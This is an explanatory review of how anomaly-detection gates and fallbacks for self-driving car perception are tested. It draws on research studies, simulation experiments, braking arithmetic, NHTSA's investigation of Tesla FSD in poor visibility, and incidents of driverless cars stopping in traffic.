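To find out whether unfamiliar images also cause more errors, Keser and colleagues ran three Cityscapes networks on Indian streets and removed the images with the highest anomaly scores. These are the results for DeepLab with ResNet-50:

| Images kept | Overlap on those images |
|---|---|
| 100% | 43.6% |
| 75% | 44.7% |
| 50% | 46.9% |
| 25% | 49.4% |

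Overlap rose at every step, and the two other networks showed the same pattern. But rejecting three-quarters of the images reduced the risk by only about a tenth, from 56.4% to 50.6%.

The experiment also keeps images that the gate would normally reject. With a threshold set on familiar images, the same gate rejected essentially all of the Indian images, so a car using it would have had essentially no camera output on those streets. This would have prevented many errors but made the car depend on its fallback throughout the drive. Keser and colleagues acknowledged that removing images assumes a perfectly reliable handover to a perfectly reliable driver.

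### Clear daylight against rain, dusk and night

Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues tested a gate on BDD100K alone in *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation* (2022). Using one data set avoids most of the problems of combining several. They trained the gate on 12,454 clear-day images and treated images taken in rain, at dusk or dawn, or at night as outliers.

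Their encoder learns by treating every training image as a class of its own. To tell so many images apart, it has to notice visual differences, and similar images end up with similar feature vectors. The last layer scales every vector to length 1, so all the vectors lie on a sphere. Ranjbar and colleagues then fitted a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays the role of a normal distribution on a sphere:

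p(v) = C(κ) × exp(κ × μᵀv)

Here v is the image's vector, μ is the average direction of the familiar vectors, and κ measures how tightly they cluster around it. C(κ) makes the total probability 1. The product μᵀv is the cosine of the angle between v and μ. If κ is 10, an image 30° from the average is about 39 times as probable as one 60° away.

Because κ and C are the same for every image, the ranking depends only on the angle. The gate is therefore almost the same as the simplest version tested by Keser and colleagues, but with an encoder trained on the familiar driving images. The AUROC values were:

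| Outliers | Autoencoder's rebuilding error | Angle-based gate |
|---|---|---|
| Rain by day | 0.612 | 0.757 |
| Dusk or dawn | 0.640 | 0.690 |
| Night | 0.780 | 0.804 |
| All three | 0.750 | 0.783 |

The new gate was better in every row, most clearly in rain. Its scores are far below the near-perfect ones from simulation, though, and with an AUROC of 0.69 at dusk, any threshold would produce many false rejections or many misses.

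Faulty labels account for some of this. Ranjbar and colleagues found dry scenes tagged as rain and daylight scenes tagged as night, along with many borderline cases. If 10% of the night images looked exactly like clear daylight, a gate that separated all the others perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.95. For mislabelling alone to lower a perfect gate's score to 0.69 at dusk, 62% of the dusk images would have to look like clear daylight, which is conceivable. The score of 0.80 at night would require 39% of the night images to look that way, so mislabelling alone is unlikely to explain it.

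In another test, they trained the gate on images without pedestrians and treated images with pedestrians as outliers. The AUROC was 0.726 and rose to 0.792 when the gate also received several consecutive frames and the driver's actions. The extra information may have helped because drivers often slow down near pedestrians. A gate in an automated car couldn't rely on this clue in the same way, because the car would slow down only if its software had already detected the pedestrian.

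Ranjbar and colleagues also compared their anomaly scores with the errors of SegNet, a segmentation network trained on 729 clear daytime images. SegNet's loss, a measure of how badly it labels an image, generally rose with the anomaly score, but with considerable scatter. This supports using unfamiliarity as a warning sign, though it doesn't show where to set the threshold.

### A fog detector that has never seen fog

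Procházková, Mikuláček and Štarha (2026), in *Hybrid Contrast-Aware Fog Detection for Automotive Vision Systems*, trained an autoencoder on about 5,000 clear-weather frames from test drives. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, it is also penalised during training if the rebuilt image differs from the original in local contrast or in the strength of its edges:

loss = pixel error + α × edge error + β × contrast error

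The weights α and β set the importance of the two extra terms. In use, the anomaly score can be the pixel error alone, which is faster to calculate, or a weighted sum of all three errors.

The detector had an AUC of 0.91 on real images of clear and foggy conditions, which is good for a small network trained without foggy images. But the two-page poster doesn't give the number of test images or the density of the fog, so it is hard to tell how the detector would perform in thin haze. It also doesn't report how a plain contrast threshold would do on the same images, which is particularly important because contrast is built into the method.

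A system that detects fog could adjust its object detector instead of rejecting the whole image. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether an object detector can recover missed objects by using a different confidence threshold for each kind of weather. A lower threshold in fog would keep more low-confidence detections of real cars, but also more false detections.

### Which changes are easy to detect, and which are dangerous?

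Gates are good at detecting changes that affect most of the image, such as snow, dense fog or a very different kind of street. Wet roads, dusk, light fog and small obstacles are harder. Results for night images vary widely. The Grounding DINO gate missed 2% of them on ACDC, while one result on BDD100K was an AUROC of 0.80. This may be partly because ACDC contains only selected stretches with intense conditions, whereas BDD100K's night images cover ordinary drives, many on brightly lit streets.

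A change that is hard to detect may also be harmless. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) added fog of different densities to Cityscapes and found that light fog was difficult to detect but barely reduced the accuracy of two segmentation networks. Detection improved as the fog reduced accuracy further. Missing 36% of images in light fog may therefore matter little if the car's perception network is as robust as the two tested.

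The same reasoning doesn't apply to obstacles. A lost wheel on the road may fill a tiny part of the image and hardly change the feature vector, yet hitting it could cause a crash. A whole-image gate that misses 16% of scenes with real obstacles needs another component that examines smaller regions. Keser and colleagues point out that existing pixel-level detectors raise many false alarms, so adding one would probably cause more unnecessary fallbacks.

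A confidence gate can remain useful even when accuracy falls sharply. *Semantic Prism* reports results for networks trained on Cityscapes and tested on ACDC's fog, night, rain and snow. Its own network had an overlap of only 46.9%, but plain softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.89, apparently for separating wrong pixels from correct ones. A more elaborate score raised the AUROC to 0.91 on the same predictions, but still gave some confident errors a low score. PSPNet had almost the same overlap on the American images, where the Mahalanobis gate had an AUC of 0.63. This doesn't prove that softmax is better, because the networks, images and gates all differ.

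*Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found something similar with synthetic weather. Thicker fog made two Cityscapes networks less accurate and their confidence less well calibrated, but their uncertainty remained almost as useful for identifying errors. In one example, though, the generally more accurate network was confident about a mistake that the other network marked as uncertain. Replacing a network with a more accurate one could therefore remove some of the gate's warnings.

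Neither Keser and colleagues nor Ranjbar and colleagues tested tunnels separately, and good results at night are weak evidence of how a gate will perform at a tunnel's entrance and exit. Testers who use BDD100K's tunnel images for a first test would have to remove any tunnel images from the gate's training data, because images selected only for clear weather and daytime can include tunnels.

The move from highways to city streets is also largely untested on real footage. The Cityscapes gates were already trained on city streets, and Ranjbar and colleagues chose their training images by weather and time of day, without separating highways from towns. Kratz's small test on downtown drives is closer to the original question, but its results varied widely between detectors.

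## Driving in simulation: whether the gate warns before a crash

In a recording, a wrong output has no effect on the next frame. When the network steers a simulated car, each command changes the position from which the next frame is seen, so small errors in the same direction add up. For example, a car might be driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on a straight road, with 0.85 m between its side and the lane marking, when the network steers it along a curve with a radius of 500 m. The sideways drift is roughly the square of the distance travelled, divided by twice the radius. The car drifts 0.1 m in the first 10 m and crosses the marking after 29 m, or 1.2 seconds. If the errors alternated between left and right from frame to frame, they would mostly cancel out.

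As the car drifts, it also encounters views that the training data may lack, because a driver who keeps to the centre of the lane rarely records the view from its edge. The network may then make larger errors, causing the car to drift faster.

Simulation therefore lets testers score a gate on whether it warns before failures, instead of on how it classifies individual frames. In the studies below, a positive is a short stretch of driving before a failure, and the true positive rate is the share of failures for which the gate gave a timely warning. If the gate raises an alarm in rain but the car drives through safely, the alarm counts as a false positive, even though the scene is an outlier.

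### SelfOracle in rain, fog, snow and darkness

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) tested SelfOracle, a gate that uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error. On three tracks in the Udacity driving simulator, SelfOracle monitored three networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering angle. The networks had learned from a human driver in sunny weather and could complete several laps in those conditions without a failure.

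SelfOracle sets its threshold from sunny driving alone. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the rebuilding errors, then picks the error that only a chosen share of familiar frames should exceed. In one example the fitted curve had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error was 15/392, or about 0.038. Allowing 5% false alarms gives a threshold of about 0.056, and 1% gives about 0.065. SelfOracle compares the threshold with the average error over several frames, so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm.

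The researchers added rain, fog, snow and a day-night cycle, which grew stronger and weaker over periods of 60 seconds. They ran 72 simulations of two laps each at up to 30 mph (13.4 m/s), nine of them in normal conditions. A failure was a collision or a departure from the road, after which the simulator put the car back on the track. An alarm counted as a correct warning only if it came roughly four to eight seconds before the failure, to leave time for a response. The best overall version, a variational autoencoder, gave these results:

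| False alarms allowed in sunshine | Failures foreseen | False positive rate in altered conditions | False positive rate in sunshine | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the results table gives 4.6% at that threshold. That 4.6% is per window of about three seconds, which amounts to roughly 55 false alarms an hour in sunshine. DeepRoad, an older method that compares each image with a sample of training images, predicted only 33% of the failures at a similar false alarm rate.

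The 11.9% false-alarm rate probably understates how often the gate was sounding an alarm in harmless windows. Stocco and Calzana counted only the first of several consecutive false alarms, reasoning that the first would already have triggered the fallback. Their table lists 16,242 harmless windows in altered conditions for a gate that never gave a false alarm, but only 8,649 for this one. If the missing 7,593 windows were all repeated alarms, this gate was sounding an alarm in 53% of the harmless windows, compared with 77% of the windows before a failure.

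SelfOracle thus seems to have detected bad conditions much better than it predicted failures. This would explain why its performance fell only slightly when the researchers required a warning six seconds ahead. They suspected that the long warning times were partly due to how they had added the weather, which changed smoothly and continuously. Alarms in heavy rain may still be correct for a gate that has to reject outliers, but if the fallback stopped the car at every alarm, the car would be stationary for much of the drive.

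### Attention maps and ensembles

SelfOracle examines only the image, so it has little to detect when the scene is familiar but the driving network is faulty. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) instead uses attention maps, which show how much the steering angle would change if each pixel changed. During normal driving, the high values follow the edges of the lane. Before a failure, some move to the background. One version of ThirdEye scores how much the map changes from one frame to the next.

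To test it, the researchers used bad weather and "mutants", versions of the DAVE-2 steering network with deliberately introduced training faults. One mutant drove straight on at a right-hand bend in sunshine. ThirdEye's score jumped a few seconds before the car left the road, while SelfOracle's crossed the threshold only afterwards.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, trained an ensemble, which is many copies of DAVE-2 with different random starting weights, and used the spread of their steering angles as the anomaly score. If five copies output 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 degrees, the standard deviation is 0.06. If they output 5, −3, 1, 8 and −6, it is 5.1. MC-Dropout, an alternative that takes less computation to train, runs a single network repeatedly with different units switched off at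 random.

The table gives average precision and the share of failures foreseen, for warnings one to three seconds ahead:

| Gate | 2022 test: precision; foreseen | 2024 test: precision; foreseen | 2024 test: foreseen 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 31%; 86% | 60%; 79% | 64% |
| ThirdEye | 44%; 99% | 24%; 88% | 82% |
| MC-Dropout, 32 runs | – | 37%; 92% | 83% |
| Ensemble of 5 | – | 78%; 94% | 84% |
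| Ensemble of 50 | – | 96%; 94% | 84% |

SelfOracle and ThirdEye ranked differently in the two tests, although both tests used the same simulations. In 2022 ThirdEye was better in both respects. In 2024 SelfOracle had much better precision and a higher combined score, even though that score gives more weight to catching failures. For the 2024 test, Grewal and colleagues replaced fixed 15-frame windows with windows based on each recording's frame rate, and gave SelfOracle a stricter threshold. They also chose the best threshold for each gate, and the best ensembles, using the same failures they reported results on, so the ensemble figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

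A more serious problem is that both studies report counting false alarms only on sunny laps. A gate that rejected every rainy, snowy or foggy frame and no sunny ones would have predicted every bad-weather failure with 100% precision. The weather results therefore can't show whether a gate predicts failures or only detects bad weather.

The mutants provide a better test because they drove in sunshine. The ensemble of five predicted all of their failures one second ahead and 81% three seconds ahead, without a false alarm. But each group of failures was compared with only one sunny lap, which gives little evidence about false alarms over hours of driving. The ensemble also appears to have scored recorded images while a mutant steered the car. If so, the disagreement among its members could not reflect the mutant's own uncertainty and was probably a response to the car's unusual position on the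 road.

Small ensembles are fast enough for a car. Five copies of this small network took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. ThirdEye took about a hundred times as long as the ensembles. An ensemble of large perception networks would need much more computation.

*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) presents Foresee, a more recent tool that uses forecasts before the car is in service. Foresee looks for near misses in CARLA, then varies those scenarios slightly to produce crashes. It exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor. Gate testers could use such failures as positives, provided they also include the near misses that did not lead to a crash.

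### Detecting when a scene changes, and why

A fallback can be more specific if the gate identifies what has changed. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) trained the DAVE-2 network on two scenes in CARLA. In heavier rain than it had seen in training, the network made steering errors that sent the car into a side wall. In another test it steered well in dim light for ten seconds, then badly once the brightness rose from 20% to 50%.

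Their gate uses a variational autoencoder that multiplies the penalty for an unusual code by a factor β greater than 1. This leaves most of the information in a few of the code's numbers. The researchers then find which of those numbers react most to rain, brightness or another labelled condition. If the number linked to rain is far from its usual range, the gate reports rain as the likely cause. They also compare each image with the preceding ones to detect when conditions change, and suggest switching to a controller that uses radar or lidar when rain makes the camera unreliable.

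The causes are hard to separate fully because conditions often occur together. Heavy rain usually darkens the scene, for example, so one number may change with both. Testers should report how often the gate identifies the correct factor, since switching controllers for the wrong reason could leave the car relying on a sensor that works no better. They should also check the paper's formulas, because it swaps the definitions of precision and recall. The swap doesn't affect F1, which weights the two equally, but it would affect the minimum sensitivity that the researchers require for each factor.

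*Robust Out-of-distribution Motion Detection and Localization in Autonomous CPS* (Feng and Easwaran, 2021) presents a detector for unusual movement, such as a car cutting into the lane. The detector measures how each part of the image moves between frames and passes this motion, without the colours, to an autoencoder. Each frame gets a p-value, roughly the share of familiar comparison frames that score at least as high. The detector combines the p-values of ten frames into a number that averages 1 in familiar driving and grows quickly when several p-values in a row are small.

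The alarm threshold is 3 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithm is natural, this equals about 20, and in theory a familiar sequence would exceed it at most 5% of the time. That limit assumes independent frames, but consecutive video frames are not independent. On 300 simulated clips, the detector had a true positive rate of 95.8% and a false positive rate of 6.3%. An earlier detector from Ramakrishna's group had the same true positive rate but a false positive rate of 38.7%. Each decision took 126 milliseconds on a desktop processor, longer than the 50 to 100 milliseconds that Ramakrishna and colleagues give as a typical interval between inputs.

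### Did anyone let the gate act?

Few studies have compared crashes with and without a gate that triggers a fallback. Stocco and Calzana scored SelfOracle's alarms on recorded images and left the fallback to future work, as Grewal and colleagues did five years later. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports a "safety gain", but this is the share of steering errors above five degrees that the monitor predicts, whether or not those errors would have led to a crash.

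The clearest comparison is still the CARLA experiment by Guerin and colleagues, but its evidence is only about four prevented accidents out of eight. If the gate made no difference, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. To have an 80% chance of showing that a gate halves a 15% crash rate, a test needs about 280 runs with the gate and 280 without. Running each scenario once with the gate and once without, in identical weather and traffic, would reduce this to about 105 pairs of runs if the gate caused no new crashes.

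*DeepGuard* (2021) describes a gate connected to predefined safety guards, which prevented up to 89% of the inconsistent behaviour that the gate predicted. This figure excludes failures the gate missed. If a gate predicted 77% of failures and its guards prevented 89% of those, 69% of all failures would be prevented. *DeepGuard* also criticises SelfOracle for starting its "healing" only after a failure. This seems to be a misunderstanding, because SelfOracle had no working fallback. Its "healing period" was the car's recovery time after a failure, which the researchers excluded from scoring.

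Xiong and colleagues also connected their collision monitor to a braking policy in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that builds dangerous scenarios from recorded drives. Their 2,439 runs came from only 14 original scenes, so the runs are far from independent. About half of the samples were dangerous. Such a set is useful for testing whether braking prevents collisions, but measuring how often the car would brake unnecessarily requires ordinary drives.

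Other work focuses on choosing the response. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) introduces FORTRESS, which uses large pretrained models to find a safe destination for a vehicle and identify dangers on the way. Its CARLA experiments compare several fallback planners that use the same path-planning and tracking methods. This isolates the quality of the plan, but testing whether a gate's alarms are worthwhile also requires a comparison with a car that ignores them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, describes a system by Musau and colleagues that calculates which states a vehicle could soon reach and hands control to a safety controller if any are dangerous. This approach doesn't depend on the image looking unfamiliar.

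*CRRL* (2026) tested recovery in CARLA on a straight road, a roundabout and a T-junction. Recovery begins only after a collision, a departure from the road or a stall, so these tests cannot measure the value of an early warning. *AutoAgent0* (2026) plans recovery manoeuvres with a model that interprets images and text, and checks the manoeuvres against rules. It also measures the delays, which matter because planning uses up part of the warning time.

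### What a two-second warning is worth

At 25 m/s, a car covers 50 m in two seconds. Whether that is enough depends on the response. Stopping distance is speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration). The table assumes automatic braking starts after 0.5 seconds and that hard braking slows the car by 7 m/s each second on a dry road and 4 m/s on a wet one.

| Response to the warning | Distance needed to stop | Speed after 50 m |
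|---|---|---|
| Automatic hard braking, dry road | 57 m | 10 m/s |
| Automatic hard braking, wet road | 91 m | 18 m/s |
| Automatic gentle braking at 2 m/s² | 169 m | 22 m/s |
| Driver brakes hard after 3 seconds, dry road | 120 m | 25 m/s |

None of these responses stops the car within 50 m. Hard braking on a dry road removes 84% of the car's kinetic energy over that distance, while the driver in the last row has not yet touched the brake. At 30 mph, the simulated car travels 40 m during a three-second warning, and hard braking stops it in about 20 m on a dry road and 29 m on a wet one. Three seconds are therefore plausibly enough to avoid a failure at that speed, as Stocco and colleagues assumed from earlier work. At 25 m/s, the car travels 75 m in three seconds, which is enough to stop on a dry road but not on a wet one.

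A braking car still has to steer, so if the gate rejects a steering network's output, the fallback needs another source of steering. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that held its wheel straight would cross the lane marking after 29 m, long before it stopped.

Guo's (2025) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Speed control methods for autonomous vehicles*, considers how a car should respond at the edge of its operational design domain. A driver may be unable or unwilling to take over, and future cars may not have a driver's seat. Pulling over can disrupt traffic and lead to rear-end collisions. Slowing down lets the car continue, but without measurements it may slow too much or too little. Guo therefore proposes that a car is still within its domain if its braking distance is shorter than the distance at which its network detects obstacles.

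In fog with a visibility of 100 m, a network that needs 22% of a lorry's contrast to detect it would do so at about 50 m. With a half-second delay on a wet road, the car can stop within that distance from 18 m/s but not from 25 m/s. A gate that detects the fog at its edge could make the car brake gently to 18 m/s over about 75 m, before any lorry appears. Driving 10 km through the fog at 18 m/s would take about two and a half minutes longer than at 25 m/s. If the same alarm made the car stop in its lane, the car would not complete its journey and would obstruct other traffic.

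Guo's rule needs a cautious estimate of the detection distance. If the network detects lorries at 50 m on average but detects one in ten only at 30 m, 18 m/s is too fast for that one. Engineers can measure these distances for fog and rain in advance, as Guo's method does in simulation before training a speed controller. The detection distance is unknown for a kind of scene that nobody has listed, so the gate can't use it to calculate a safe speed.

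### Noise, traffic and drivers

Simulated rain can reproduce drops in the air without the smeared windshield, the spray from a lorry or the camera's exposure adjustments. Kratz's results on simulated and recorded roads suggest that a gate may rely on rendering details that a real camera doesn't produce. *MarMot* (2023) tested its monitor in SelfOracle's simulator set-up and on a small rover, which has a real camera and follows a road marked with coloured tape. *MarMot* acknowledges that the rover is still far from a real self-driving car.

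The Udacity tests also had no traffic behind the car, so braking could not cause a rear-end collision. If two cars travel 30 m apart at 25 m/s and the second driver brakes equally hard but 1.5 seconds later, the second car needs an extra 37.5 m to stop and hits the first. Simulators such as CARLA can include a following car, but the result depends on the reaction time and following distance the tester chooses. Testers should vary both and count rear-end collisions as well as the crashes the gate prevents.

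Simulations without human participants can't measure how a driver would respond to the warning. A driver who is watching the road might brake within a second, while one who is reading a message has to look up and understand the situation first. Repeated false alarms may also make drivers slower to respond or lead them to switch the system off. SelfOracle raised 55 false alarms an hour in sunshine at its more sensitive setting, and at that rate it would be unrealistic to assume that a driver responds to every warning the same way.

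## Cars on public roads: investigations and legal requirements

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, and it perceives the road only through cameras. Tesla added a degradation detection system when it began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021. The system is meant to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and warn the driver. It resembles a rejection gate, but it falls back on a driver who should already be watching the road. Since October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has been investigating crashes that happened while FSD was in use in poor visibility.

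### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA opened the investigation on October 17, 2024, after Tesla reported four crashes in which a car with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the problem broadly, as a failure of the "system engineering controls" to react appropriately to poor visibility. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.

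The fatal crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. In *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024), Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a non-profit group, said that the agency had previously put the responsibility on the driver but was now asking whether the system could detect hazards at all.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). The case now covers 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one fatal, as reported in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

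### What NHTSA alleges and what it has found

NHTSA now alleges a narrower defect than it did in 2024. It alleges that in poor visibility the degradation detection system fails to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately. It has not concluded that this defect exists. After the engineering analysis, NHTSA will either close the case or press for a recall.

The findings so far concern individual crashes. In those that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave an alert only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency's questions revealed more crashes in which the alert was missing or came too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the perception software and its monitor both failed.

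Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla's analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them. Even if the nine were a random sample of such crashes, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 7% to 70%. If Tesla's engineers used any of the nine to design the update, the estimate has the same flaw as testing a gate on the outliers used to tune it. NHTSA's concerns extend to the updated system. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

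Tesla generally maintains that FSD cannot drive the car by itself and that the driver must be ready to intervene at all times. Ott reports in *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* that the company has argued this to regulators and in court. The argument bears on who is responsible for a crash, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings work. A driver who is watching the road can see the fog but not whether the software has stopped detecting a lorry in it.

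In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates camera degradation in glare. NHTSA noted the claim without endorsing it, and later asked for the tests behind it. The agency also wants everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the document's title proves little because its contents are not public.

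NHTSA sent its latest questions on July 2, 2026, and gave Tesla until August 12 to answer. Electrek (2026) reported that failing to answer fully could cost the company up to $27,874 a day. The press seems not to have reported a reply by early October, but Tesla may have answered confidentially or got more time. The agency granted a five-week extension in its separate investigation into traffic violations, which Ott describes.

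### The July letter as a list of test measures

Several of the 24 requests in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) would make a good test plan for any gate that warns a driver.

| What NHTSA asked Tesla to provide | What a tester could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Time from a condition coming into view to its recognition | How late the gate detects the change |
| Time from recognition to the decision to stay engaged or disengage | How long the car keeps using impaired cameras before the software decides |
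| Time from first detection to an alert | How much the warning adds to the delay |
| Time from an alert to disengagement | How long the driver has to take over |
| Conditions that the system cannot recognise | Known misses |
| Greatest distance for detecting and for classifying objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare | How fast the car can safely go in each |
| Counts of true and false positives and negatives, with the threshold | Error rates at the setting the cars actually use |

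The delays in recognising fog, alerting the driver and starting to brake add up, so two systems that both count as having detected the fog can give the driver very different amounts of warning. Suppose a fog bank becomes visible 200 m ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s. If the system takes three seconds to recognise the fog and another second to alert the driver, the alert comes 100 m before the fog. If recognition takes seven seconds, the alert comes at the edge of the fog, and a driver who needs three seconds to start braking is 75 m inside it when braking begins.

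To measure the first interval, testers would have to decide from video when the fog came into view. Glare may not be visible in advance, because a car can come over a hill straight into low sun. A good test would therefore report results for gradual and sudden conditions separately.

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers airborne matter or light sources that the car cannot clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside it, since wipers and headlights can deal with them. A condition counts because of its effect on the system, so thin fog that the network handles well would not be a positive. This is similar to scoring a gate by the errors it catches, but it applies to a stretch of road instead of a single frame.

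NHTSA asked specifically about two of Tesla's software components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asked how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust their training, validation and test data contain, and requested ten random examples of each condition that triggers them. Tesla has not published how the components work, but these questions suggest that they learned from labelled examples of known conditions. If so, they may do worse on conditions that nobody labelled, such as smoke from a burning field.

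NHTSA also asked about every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking or slowing in poor visibility, and how each one affected the rate of misses. A fall in complaints about sudden braking could hide a rise in missed warnings.

Even a timely alert can fail if the driver doesn't notice it. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency wants to know why. The agency also asked whether each of 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, was accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. A driver who believes that has less reason to look up when a yellow message appears, so a test of the warning should include drivers who have read such claims.

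### What crash reports leave out

The nine crashes show that FSD can fail to warn the driver in time, but not how often it fails. Suppose it meets dangerous visibility 10,000 times and warns the driver in time on 9,900 of those occasions. If half of the other 100 drivers crash, and 1 in 10,000 of the warned drivers does, there will be 50 crashes without a timely warning and about one with a timely warning. Investigators would then find late or missing alerts in almost every crash, even though the system failed to warn in time on only 1% of occasions. If it failed on 30% of occasions, there would be more crashes, but investigators would still find late or missing alerts in almost all of them.

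Calculating a true positive rate also requires counting correct warnings, which nobody reports. People also don't report a fog bank that the system missed if the road was empty or the driver took over unprompted. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help calculate a crash rate, but it didn't ask Tesla to separate miles driven in fog from miles driven in sunshine.

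Larger counts have the same problem. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported 236 crashes of Teslas using driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. The total covers both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, and includes crashes in all visibility conditions. The record may also reflect an increase in miles driven.

The reports may be incomplete, and some arrive late. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. According to *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they occurred.

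Outsiders can check very little of this. Tesla filed a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) with its first answers. By the time of the upgrade, the investigation's public page held 55 documents, and Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all were fully redacted or were requests for redaction. The public may never see the error counts and time intervals, even if Tesla supplies them.

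### When a driverless car stops

Tesla is developing a driverless taxi service based on FSD, and NHTSA raised its open visibility investigation when it wrote to the company about those plans in 2025. A driverless car has no driver to warn, so when its perception system rejects a scene, the car has to slow down, stop or request remote help. Other road users can see the resulting loss of availability.

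In April 2023, dense fog in San Francisco led several of Waymo's driverless taxis to stop on a residential street, where they blocked traffic, the San Francisco Chronicle reported. Stopping may have been safer for each car than continuing to drive with poor visibility. But a stationary car in fog is an obstacle that other drivers see late, and several cars using the same software will tend to make the same decision in the same place.

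A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that a fallback relying on remote staff can be overloaded when many cars need it at once. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation first. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but that a sudden rise in requests created a backlog and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

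Such a queue can form quickly. Suppose 40 operators need 30 seconds for each request, so they can answer 80 a minute. If 500 cars each ask once every ten minutes, 50 requests arrive each minute and the operators can keep up. If a power cut makes every car ask once every four minutes, 125 requests arrive each minute and the queue grows by 45 a minute. After ten minutes, a new request has to wait more than five minutes. A test that scores one car at a time would miss this problem, because each request on its own is reasonable and quick to answer.

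US Senator Markey (2026), who investigated companies' remote help operations, wrote to NHTSA that the companies' policies, standards and staff qualifications differ widely. The consequences of rejecting a scene probably differ between companies too.

A stopped car is especially harmful when it blocks an emergency vehicle. In July 2026, NHTSA publicly called on developers to address what it described as a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), local media reported that a Waymo car in Dallas partially blocked the route of fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building. AI Directory mentions a driverless car that blocked an ambulance in Austin for about two minutes. These cases illustrate the harm a badly placed stop can do, but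 neither account shows that a gate had rejected the scene, so they don't indicate how often gates cause such stops.

A car that stops on a fast road can cause a fatal crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stationary in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops, so there is no evidence that poor visibility or the perception system rejecting the scene caused them. Anyone who assumes that stopping is a safe fallback should still take these crashes into account.

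A car can stop even though its perception system failed to reject the scene in time. Hoodline (2026) reported that robotaxis stalled in floodwater in Austin. A car that stops in the water probably recognised the flood too late, if at all, but a tester who simply counted stops would record a success.

### Handing back control before tunnels and in rain

Under conditional automation, also called Level 3, drivers may look away from the road but have to take over when the car prompts them. One example is Mercedes's Drive Pilot, which Land Line says is authorised only for certain roads in California and Nevada. Mercedes also requires the driver to take over for tunnels and in heavy rain. The car uses its cameras and a moisture sensor in a wheel well to detect wet roads.

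A map shows where a tunnel begins, and spray in the wheel well indicates a wet road even if the camera image looks normal, so neither check needs to judge whether an image looks unfamiliar. Such checks are simple and largely independent of the perception network, but they work only for conditions the designers listed in advance, and the map must be up to date.

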